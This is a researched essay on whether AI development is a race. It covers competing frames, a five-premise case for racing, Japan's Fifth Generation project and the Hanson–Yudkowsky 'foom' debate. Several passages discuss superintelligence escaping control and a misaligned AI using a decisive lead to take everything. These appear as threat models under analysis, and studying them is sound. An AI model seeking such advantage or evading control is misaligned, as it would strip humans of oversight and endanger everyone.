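# Is AI development a race? The arguments for and against

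## What is claimed when AI development is called a race

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. A few companies, most of them American and most of the rest Chinese, train the strongest systems using enormous quantities of data and specialised chips. The companies compete for customers and money, and their governments compete for power. Politicians, executives and journalists often call this competition a race, and many conclude that their own side has to go faster.

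The urgency comes from expectations about where AI may be heading. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. There is no agreed test for either. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived.

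One route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Rendall and colleagues think an early stage is arguably under way, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. If each generation sped up the next by enough, capability would rise very fast, which is called an intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether one project could leave all others behind this way. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals permanently is called a decisive strategic advantage.

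Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. This is hard because developers train systems by rewarding good behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training.

### Who is running

People who say "race" do not all have the same runners in mind.

Some people who call AI development a race mean the competition between companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others compete to release the best model, and the order at the top changes often. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the race to AGI that actually exists is this one, between mostly American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a passage in which he calls the story of a US–China race for global dominance in significant respects a fiction, and says that almost only Westerners promote its stronger forms.

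Others mean a race between states, above all the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, referring to the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. Talk of a race between companies easily becomes talk of a race between states, which can help the companies. A firm whose closest rival is another Californian firm can still ask Washington for lighter rules by arguing that China is catching up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites OpenAI's warning to the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

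The third contest is between humans and machines, and nobody enters it on purpose. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between states carries two old dangers, that the rival wins or that the race sets off a war, and a new one, that superintelligence escapes control and neither state wins. Hurrying brings a competitor closer to the prize in the other two contests, but here it creates the opponent sooner and leaves less time for alignment, which is the humans' side of the contest. Advocates of speed reply that alignment researchers may need more capable systems, both to study and as fellow researchers, so slowing AI could also slow alignment work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument but goes on to reject racing.

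### Races, competitions and arms races

Many kinds of competition are not races. In an October 2026 column for the newspaper Mint, Nitin Pai, director of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre, gave three conditions for a race: there must be a definite finish line, crossing it first must bring a big reward, and those who finish later must be unable to get that reward. He observes that two drivers may race each other down a highway, but the other motorists reach their own destinations in their own time.

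Pai thinks AI fails all three conditions. Few people can define AGI, so it makes a poor finish line, and most users will be content with a model somewhat behind the best. This looks about right for the commercial contest between companies. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that AI products have few network effects, meaning that they gain little usefulness from having more users. Network effects often help the first big firm in a market keep its lead. Customers can switch models when another gets cheaper or better.

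But a decisive strategic advantage, if AI could deliver one, would meet all three conditions. It is a definite state, the reward for reaching it is enormous, and by definition the winner can shut everyone else out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum build their account of racing on this point. They remark that there is no such thing as a "GDP race", since growth has no goal state, and they do not count a contest for ordinary national benefits from AI as a race to AGI. So whether AI development counts as a race depends largely on whether being first to AGI would bring lasting dominance. Those who think so usually appeal to recursive self-improvement. Pai calls that argument strong, but says it works only if capability compounds faster than it leaks to rivals and escapes diminishing returns.

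An arms race, by contrast, is a build-up in which each side adds weapons because the other does. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed that military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 percent a year, sometimes by 20 to 25 percent, compared with a normal rate of 4 to 5 percent. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied this test to military AI. He used an estimate of $5 billion for American defence research and development on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget, and concluded that the spending was far too small to count as an arms race. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent and described a competition over who adopts AI well.

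These figures are evidence against an arms race between militaries. They reveal little about the race to AGI, where most of the spending is by private companies on general-purpose systems. Scharre noted that counting private money would make the sums larger and the word "arms" less fitting. He prefers to speak of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind and everyone may end up worse off. That can happen without a surge in military budgets.

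It is also hard to know who is ahead in AI. In the naval and nuclear build-ups that gave the phrase "arms race" its meaning, governments with good intelligence could count battleships or missiles. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA complains that there are so many AI statistics that people can pick ones to support any story they like. Rendall and colleagues see a worse problem, which is that two governments that cannot measure the balance of power may each go to war expecting to win.

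The space race is the other common comparison. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan invoked it directly. Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no equivalent to planting a flag on the Moon. Pai objects that neither the space race nor the atomic race kept newcomers out or gave anyone a decisive advantage. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge University project on AI and geopolitics, also denies that AI has a finish line, but she recommends the comparison. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she takes the space race as proof that diplomacy can turn a dangerous rivalry into a system of rules. People use the comparison to support opposite policies, so choosing it settles less than it seems to.

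### From "this is a race" to "go faster"

Even if AI development is a race, it takes further premises to conclude that we should speed up. Someone in a race toward a cliff, for example, has good reason to stop. It is also possible to want a lot of AI quickly without accepting that its development is a race. Pai rejects that description but wants India's public policy to concentrate on rapid adoption.

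Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing to AGI if its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the goal of getting there before others. In practice, such an actor avoids anything that slows its own development and tries to slow its competitor's. They use a table of payoffs for two sides to show why the advice to race can look compelling. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory. The result depends only on how the outcomes are ranked, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute that ranking. If racing together carries a serious chance of catastrophe, it may be the worst outcome, and then a side does better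 to hold back when the other races.

Calling AI development a race can also help make it one. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares what officials and internet users in the US and China wrote about the same Chinese AI model. It describes a loop in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which then serve as evidence of a race. Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, similarly argues that once each side assumes any restraint lets the other get ahead, acceleration looks rational to both. Paraná says outright that the rivalry is real, and neither argument shows otherwise. But because claims about a race can lead to spending, a government's AI spending is weak evidence that it was racing before anyone told it that it had to.

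In *Mainframes*, published in August 2020, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied how often people describe AI development as a race, and for what purpose. They examined more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019, drawn from the news agency Reuters and two American outlets, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. They used the term "competition frame" for any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether companies or governments. "Arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" all counted.

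They also sorted the uses by whether the writer invoked the frame to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change, or to criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose, though the share of motivation and critique grew over the period. In the United States, the people who most often used the frame to motivate change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. The number of articles with the frame rose, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

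A much larger count followed. Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, searched 7.9 million articles from 2012 to 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. They compared the competition frame with three others:

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
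| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

So competition was the most common of the four frames, but it was still rare, because most AI coverage was company news that used none of them. The search, which looked for words like "rivalry" or "arms race" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, probably missed many articles. When the researchers read a sample of 250 articles, they found six that it should have caught. If that rate held across all the articles without a frame, the search missed nearly 3,000, about as many as it found for all four frames together. Some of the coverage was also publicity, since the largest source of the competition frame, with 380 uses, was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases.

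Both counts stop before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so neither measures how common the race frame is now. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) studied 12,924 news articles published since 2022, but it coded the moral of each story rather than the race frame. It found that North American coverage leaned towards caution, largely because North American news is gloomier in general.

### The case for racing in five premises

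In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin sums up the view he criticises in Washington: the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage, so America must accelerate as hard as it can and deny China chips and technology. This argument seems to need five premises. The list is a reconstruction from what advocates and critics say, and advocates do not usually state the argument in this form.

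1. Inevitability: someone will build advanced AI soon, whatever we do.
2. Prize: the first to build it gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. Stakes: a rival's win would be much worse than ours.
4. Speed: hurrying makes us likelier to be first.
5. Risk: the danger added by hurrying is smaller than the gain.

The nine cases that follow test these premises, and who "we" are changes from one case to the next.

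The claim that AGI is inevitable rules out the possibility that nobody builds it. It combines two claims that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum keep separate: that AGI is feasible soon, and that some other actor is racing to build it or will. The first could be true even if the second is false.

The prize premise has the most prominent believers. President Trump said in 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. A sceptic writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that unless the advantage is immediately decisive, Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely, as other countries followed America in building the atomic bomb.

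The stakes premise rests on the fear that an authoritarian state would use a decisive advantage to entrench its rule over everyone. That fear depends on the prize premise, because a rival that is only six months ahead cannot do this.

The premise that a leader can stay ahead by accelerating is disputed. Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge about AI spreads so easily that a leader who accelerates may speed up its competitors too. For example, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because those depend on factories and know-how that nobody can download. Abiri's objection is that well-designed regulation often helps innovation, so scrapping it may add little speed.

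Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, stated the risk premise when he said of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Haste in military engineering has had deadly results before. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Its developers, under pressure from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

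A rough inequality shows how the premises fit together. Let *p* be the amount by which hurrying raises our chance of being first, and *V* the difference in value between our winning and the rival's winning. Let *r* be the amount by which hurrying raises the chance of a catastrophe, and *C* the cost of that catastrophe. Hurrying pays if

*p* × *V* > *r* × *C*.

The speed premise is that *p* is well above zero, the prize and stakes together make *V* large, and the risk premise is the inequality itself. Suppose that hurrying adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning and one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. Then hurrying is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be less than ten times as bad as losing. People may readily accept that if they have a serious accident in mind, but probably not if they are thinking of human extinction.

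The inequality also holds the rival's pace fixed, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think is the mistake in the case for racing. If the rival speeds up because we do, *p* shrinks toward zero and *r* grows, because both sides are then taking less care.

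## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the AI race of the 1980s

In the 1980s the United States, Britain and the European Community spent billions of dollars on computer research, partly because they feared Japan was about to win a race for AI. That race is over, so we can compare the predictions with what happened.

The fear had some basis. Japanese carmakers and electronics firms had taken large markets from American companies, and Japan's share of the memory chip market was growing. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which many people credited with the country's post-war growth, presented plans for a ten-year project to develop a "fifth generation" of computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The fifth was meant to converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures,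 and reason from stored knowledge.

### A computer that works by proof

The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo in April 1982 to run the project. According to ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, future computers would mainly draw logical inferences from stores of knowledge. ICOT therefore chose logic programming as its basic language and designed its hardware to match.

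In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules instead of a list of steps, and the computer answers a question by finding a proof. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yumi's father, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can prove that Aiko is Yumi's grandparent. A hard question may take millions of such inferences, but many of them do not depend on one another, so hundreds of processors could work on them at once. ICOT aimed for a machine that made between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, when a typical workstation made about 100,000. The schedule allowed three years for basic research, four for the parts and three for a working prototype.

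The Japanese government promised about $450 million for the project and expected companies to add at least as much. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the final investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The project was small by the standards of Japanese industry, and Tokyo Weekender's *Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Project* reports that its budget never exceeded 1 percent of what the country's electronics industry spent on research each year. Its reputation was much bigger, and the Los Angeles Times' *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) recalled a planned "multibillion-dollar effort" comparable to the Moon landing.

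### Feigenbaum's warning

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists such as doctors or chemists. He knew the Japanese project well because its planners had consulted him. The historian Colin Garvey recounts in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) that Feigenbaum praised the project in a speech at its launch conference in Tokyo, then went home and toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it.

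Garvey thinks the warning was a way to get money. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had cut its AI funding in the 1970s after researchers promised far more than they delivered. A threat might persuade the agency to fund AI again. The warning did bring in money, but Feigenbaum may also have believed it. He had spent years on expert systems, and a national project built around similar ideas would have looked formidable to him.

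In 1983 Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was replacing raw materials as the source of wealth, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, was trying to become "the dominant industrial power in the world". America, they wrote, might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". In an extract printed by the magazine Creative Computing, *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), they wrote that the new machines could give Japan "the lead in this race to become a postindustrial society". They expected knowledge technology to turn a small advantage into a decisive one in any competition. They added that America would have to take part and could choose only when to do so.

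Some reviewers adopted the same language. The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race* described a contest for the rewards of being "first and best", and Birss's *Computers that think in Japanese?* called the book "a call to arms".

The same extract contains reasons for doubt. When Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited ICOT in August 1982, they found forty researchers at long tables, with a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere. Some of the companies had lent staff only because MITI pressed them to, and expected the project to embarrass Japan. Feigenbaum and McCorduck still thought the odds were better than sceptics supposed. They argued that Japan had a national policy built on a correct view of the future economy, and the will to turn its passion for knowledge into technology.

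### How Washington used the threat

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the fullest history of the American government's response. It reports that other computer scientists derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little", but Congress believed him. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start a new AI programme, and Battista recommended that he spend substantially more.

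Cooper and Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and taking the wrong approach. Cooper still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted, and he said he had made the trip specifically to collect material for that argument. The executive summary of DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), justified the programme by military needs and recent technical advances, and did not mention Japan. It promised a driverless vehicle, a computerised assistant for pilots and a system to help manage a naval battle. President Reagan signed the funding into law that December.

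This is unusually good evidence of how a race argument worked in practice. The best-informed officials thought the rival was weak but told Congress otherwise, because it helped them get a programme they wanted for other reasons.

The book cannot explain the whole response. American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that settled in Austin, Texas, in January 1983, months before Lehmann-Haupt (1983) reviewed the book for the New York Times. They were reacting to Japanese research consortia in general, which had already done well in chips. Britain followed with the Alvey programme, and the European Community with ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology. Garvey says the size of the American budget inspired ESPRIT's even larger one.

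| Programme | Where | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Japan | $417 million, 1982–1992 |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | United States | $1 billion over ten years |
| MCC | United States | nearly $70 million a year by 1985 |
| Alvey | Britain | $500 million |
| ESPRIT | European Community | $1.5 billion over five years |

Excluding MCC, the Western programmes total about $3 billion, roughly seven times the Japanese figure. The comparison is loose because the Western programmes covered much more than AI, but it casts doubt on the idea that the West was complacent.

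### What came of it

ICOT built five models of parallel computer, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, which is run by Japan's computing society. The museum describes the system as the fastest and largest of its kind in the world. ICOT also wrote programs for the machines, including one for legal reasoning and one that proved theorems. But the machines could not hold a conversation or learn as people do, and hardly anyone outside the project had a use for them.

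One reason was that ordinary computers improved so fast. Workstations from companies such as Sun, and machines using Intel's chips, overtook ICOT's specialised hardware and could also do everything else customers wanted. Another reason was ICOT's choice of programming language. To coordinate many processors, ICOT adopted a form of logic programming in which the computer commits to one line of proof and discards the alternatives. This made parallel work manageable but gave up much of the ability to search for other proofs, which had been a large part of logic programming's appeal. Some of the original goals, such as common sense, also needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule.

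The American programme also missed its main goal, and Roland and Shiman conclude that it never achieved machine intelligence. DARPA cancelled the driverless vehicle and the pilot's assistant, and by the early 1990s it had redirected the effort towards fast general computing. Britain's Alvey programme ended in 1990. Garvey complains that American commentators called the Japanese project a failure without holding the Western programmes to the same standard.

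### The five premises in the 1980s

Feigenbaum told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". He may have been right in the long run, but the case for a crash programme depended on that era arriving soon and through the methods Japan had chosen. Japan really was trying to build the technology, but it was a mistake to think this was feasible within ten years.

There was no agreed finish line beyond the prototype, and ICOT reached that without gaining an advantage over anyone. Even a more successful prototype might not have given Japan a lasting lead, because ICOT published its research and eventually gave away about 100 software packages, so competitors could have learned from it. Japanese firms did profit from AI in the meantime by using expert systems in their factories and offices. In 1994 the Stanford University News Service reported Feigenbaum's account of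 their success, including one company that estimated it was saving about $8 million a year. These savings came from using an existing technology, and one company's savings did not stop another from using it too.

Historians disagree about Japan's aims. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, says the project was an effort to overtake the American computer industry. Garvey stresses that it was basic research with no plans for commercial products. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had worked with ICOT, recalled that one aim was prestige, because Japan wanted to refute the charge that it only exploited other countries' ideas. MITI could have wanted both prestige and a stronger computer industry, and neither would have ruined the United States. The more serious worry was that American weapons might come to depend on Japanese chips, but that could happen without Japan being ahead in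 AI, and it was a reason to support chip manufacturing.

The speed premise also held up poorly. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, explains what went wrong with expert systems. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second, while DARPA wanted 30,000 rules, applied at 12,000 a second. Computers became fast enough, but nobody found a workable way to write and manage knowledge on that scale, so extra money and urgency did not bring the goal much closer. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, had recommended backing powerful microcomputers instead, which the market was already improving. Roland and Shiman note that DARPA's programme neither anticipated nor led that development, so in effect the technology that beat Japan's machines came largely from outside the race.

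Brooks also feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American campaign group, warned against giving unreliable computers control of nuclear weapons, and DARPA's plan did say that missile defence would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems. The programme never produced anything capable enough to test that fear. In the rough inequality for when hurrying is worthwhile, both *p* and *r* turned out to be tiny. The 1980s therefore offer evidence about exaggerated prizes and rivals, but very little about whether it is safe to hurry when the technology works.

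### What the false alarm was good for

Much of the money paid for useful research. DARPA's support helped show that computers with thousands of processors could work, and speech recognition met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. The agency also backed MOSIS, a service that let students and researchers have their own chip designs made cheaply. MOSIS had started earlier but grew during the programme, and it handled 1,880 projects in 1989. The driverless vehicles of the 1980s were slow and easily confused, yet *ARPA and SCI* links them to DARPA's later driving competitions and then to Waymo's robotaxis.

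DART was software that planned military transport during the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report that some people say it justified everything the programme spent on AI. Victor Reis, a former DARPA director, said it had repaid thirty years of the agency's AI funding within months. Reis was not a neutral judge, but even a much smaller saving would still be a benefit.

These benefits are a good argument for funding research, but a weaker one for calling it a race, because none of them depended on beating Japan. An advocate of racing could answer that Congress would not have funded the research without the fear of Japan, which may well be true. But that fear also led DARPA to promise specific machines it could not deliver, and Roland and Shiman think such promises give agencies a reason to hide their failures.

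ICOT would have had difficulties with logic programming whatever DARPA did, which weakens the argument that the alarm only looks false because people acted on it. Roland and Shiman find that America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, and they give DARPA's programme some of the credit. However, they add that even some of the programme's supporters thought Japan had been on the wrong path before America responded.

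Past false alarms, including those of 1983, are a reason to distrust the dates in today's warnings about an AI race and the people who profit from them, but they cannot show that the predicted events will never happen. In his review of the book, *The Computer in Your Future* (1983), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum rightly doubted the Japanese timetable, pointing out that American researchers had claimed to be close to the same goals a quarter of a century earlier. But one of those early American predictions, that a computer would become the world's chess champion within ten years, more or less came true about thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

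The alarm over Japan was false because Japan's approach did not work, its project was small, and there was no lasting lead to win. Whether the case applies to a new rival depends on which of these reasons still hold. The first plainly does not, since current AI systems do many of the things that ICOT only hoped for. The second depends on the rival. Garvey, who thinks the Japanese threat was empty, wrote in 2018 that the Chinese one might have some substance, because China had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was investing heavily. The plan alone is weak evidence, as MITI had an ambitious plan too. The investment is better evidence, though it does not settle whether being first would bring a lasting lead.

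## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008: would the first engineered mind win everything?

The best-known argument for a lasting lead in AI starts from the limits of the human brain. Evolution produced it slowly and without foresight, and nobody can copy or rebuild it. If engineers built a mind without those limits, it could improve its own design and leave every competitor behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this view in late 2008 against Robin Hanson, who thought advances in AI would spread too widely for anyone to win everything. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in capability.

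Yudkowsky predicted that the leap would be fast, taking weeks or hours instead of decades, and local, happening inside one system. He noticed that most critics disputed the speed, while Hanson disputed the locality. The prize premise in the case for racing, that the first to build advanced AI gains a large and lasting advantage, seems to depend on both. If AI improved overnight everywhere, no project would pull ahead, and if one project led but progress was slow, the others would have time to catch up.

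### What evolution left undone

Natural selection works on small random changes and keeps those with an immediate benefit. Yudkowsky remarked that it needs hundreds of generations to have much effect and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. A mutation that would speed up later evolution but brings no benefit within the next couple of generations dies out. So the human brain may be far from the best possible design, even though it is the best thinker we know of.

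The human brain also has physical limits. It has to fit in a skull, which holds roughly 1.4 litres, and it runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs. Yudkowsky put the top speed of its neurons at about a hundred signals a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, 20 million times as many. A computer could not necessarily think 20 million times faster, because billions of neurons work at once and a chip may need many cycles to do what one neuron does in a single firing. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer, though he admitted that he had no real numbers to support this. The strongest AI systems today still need large banks of specialised chips.

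Software has other advantages that do not depend on that guess. A program's owner can copy it, edit it and run it on more machines. Yudkowsky compared the brains of our ancestors, which grew about fivefold in five million years, with a hypothetical AI that spreads to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

Yudkowsky compared humans with chimpanzees to argue that a small improvement might have a large effect. By his figures, the two species share 95 percent of their DNA, and the human brain is only three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size. Yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees depend on humans for their survival. Progress also did not get harder along the way, since evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. If minds work like this in general, an AI project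 that was slightly ahead might cross some threshold and become incomparably more powerful than the runner-up.

Yudkowsky himself called this only a light suggestion of a threshold. A few million years is long enough for many separate changes to add up, and AI built by programmers might develop quite differently.

### A mind that does its own redesign

Yudkowsky put more weight on recursive self-improvement. People have invented writing and science, but with much the same brains, which nobody knows how to rewrite. An AI that did AI research would be changing the system that does the research.

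Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. If you spend the interest, your total earnings grow in a straight line, reaching $30 after three years. If you buy more bonds with it, the total grows exponentially, because the amount you earn depends on how much you already have. In symbols, *y* = *m* × *t* becomes d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*. Human technology already grows roughly exponentially even though our brains have not changed, so he expected faster than exponential growth once technology was improving the brains too.

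Yudkowsky also expected the change to be abrupt, and compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away if *k* is 0.9994, but at 1.0006, the value Fermi's reactor reached, it doubled every two minutes until Fermi stopped it. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would similarly either die away or accelerate rapidly. He considered smooth, moderate growth unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

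Yudkowsky had a separate argument for locality. In 2008 almost every ambitious AI project had its own design, and no program could plug in what another had learned. An AI would find it much easier to improve its own code than to sell the improvement to a differently built competitor, so the gains would accumulate inside one system. Yudkowsky thought this might happen even if projects shared their work. If they all shared everything up to a certain day, one of them could make the next discovery the day after, keep it, and be able to take over. An AI with goals unlike ours would then have no reason to settle for trade, since it could take everything.

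### Hanson: leads leak

Hanson began with the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The plan was sound, and by 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky was flabbergasted by the comparison, objecting that a mouse does not make its inventor more intelligent.

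Hanson's main argument was that a lead stays smaller when others can copy it. He agreed that humans had gained a vast lead over chimpanzees, but he thought this was because useful genes cannot cross between species. The first farmers and the first industrialists also had big advantages, but their leads were far smaller because other people imitated them. He asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading to other AIs in the same way.

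Hanson also expected designs to converge. New technologies start in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a standard one, after which competitors can share improvements. He thought AI would depend more on content than on clever architecture. By content he meant everything that helps a mind focus its attention well, including a large inheritance of human knowledge. He compared a mind to a city, which works because countless details fit together, and said we do not expect anyone to discover a theory of cities that makes one city suddenly rule the rest.

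Hanson expected AI to arrive first as software copies of human brains, and he could not see how the leading project would be much more than a year ahead. Even so, he thought its owners might make trillions of dollars, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. Many governments would race for an advantage that large. But Britain's advantage did not last, because its rivals industrialised too and some overtook it.

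Later developments have favoured each of them on different points. Nearly all leading language models now use versions of the transformer, as Hanson's view of standards would suggest. Developers can also train one model on the outputs of another (distillation), so knowledge moves between AI systems much more easily than Yudkowsky thought. Modern models do need an enormous amount of human writing. But Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data to the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and the method that worked is close to that. He had admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, but it produced nothing comparable. Yudkowsky was also closer to right in doubting that AI would consist of many narrow specialists, since a single model now writes code, translates and does mathematics. But the points about sharing matter most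 for the prize premise, and Hanson has done better on those.

The debate also contains an early version of the argument about racing China. The economist James Miller wrote in a guest post that governments would put trillions into "Manhattan Projects" for AI. He thought the American and Chinese militaries might fall into a prisoner's dilemma, each taking huge risks to be first. He hoped America would be so far ahead that China would not try. Hanson replied that there need not be a race to win, then wrote a post about what he called total tech wars. He argued that any new technology can look like a war if each side believes the other is committed to total victory, and that this belief is self-fulfilling. He mentioned a "vast graveyard of wasteful government projects" that people had justified in this way. That description fits some of the projects funded in the 1980s out of fear of Japan.

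Yudkowsky answered that prophecies of this kind fulfil themselves only in some conditions. If progress is gradual enough, nobody can take everything even when everybody hoards, while very abrupt progress lets somebody take everything even when everybody shares. Attitudes decide the outcome only between these extremes, and he thought AI was one of the abrupt cases. This framing makes the value of cooperation depend on facts about the technology. It also means that someone who thinks AI is a middling case should be very careful about calling it a race.

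### Are apes and humans a guide to AI?

Later critics re-examined the evolutionary evidence. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting for general intelligence until late. Chimpanzees' ancestors survived by finding food, mating and managing one another, and being slightly better at inventing things did little for them. Once culture and technology started to affect who survived, selection began to favour the abilities behind them, and progress was quick. On this account, a large improvement in those abilities had been easy to make all along, but hadn't happened because selection didn't favour it.

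AI companies do reward useful work, and they train and test their models on it all the time, so they should pick up such improvements gradually, as they become available. Christiano still expected AI to transform the economy very quickly, but he thought slightly weaker systems would have substantial effects first. His argument relies on companies measuring the right things. If their tests missed an ability important for research, it could still arrive as a surprise.

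Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gave a different explanation of the human leap. (The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities could suddenly broaden while its alignment fails to keep up.) Animals learn throughout their lives, but they pass on their genes and almost none of what they learned. If a brain makes two small updates a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while evolution takes one step. Humans avoid some of this loss by teaching their children. Pope estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survives, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

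On this account, the leap came from removing one absurd bottleneck, and AI training has nothing like it. Developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run and keep the result. They don't train a model for billions of steps, make one small adjustment to its design, and then delete everything it learned. So no project could set off a similar leap by accidentally removing such a bottleneck. Pope concludes that we should stop using human evolution to forecast AI, even as an illustration.

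The explanation also affects the question of who wins. If culture made the difference, the winner was a large population that shared its knowledge, and no single clever human left the rest behind. That is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's.

But Pope accepts that AI could improve very fast once it contributes more to AI research than people do. He expects this to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and easier to manage, because researchers can experiment on current systems. He therefore rebuts Yudkowsky's comparison with apes but not his stronger argument, which is about recursive self-improvement.

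### How fast could the loop run?

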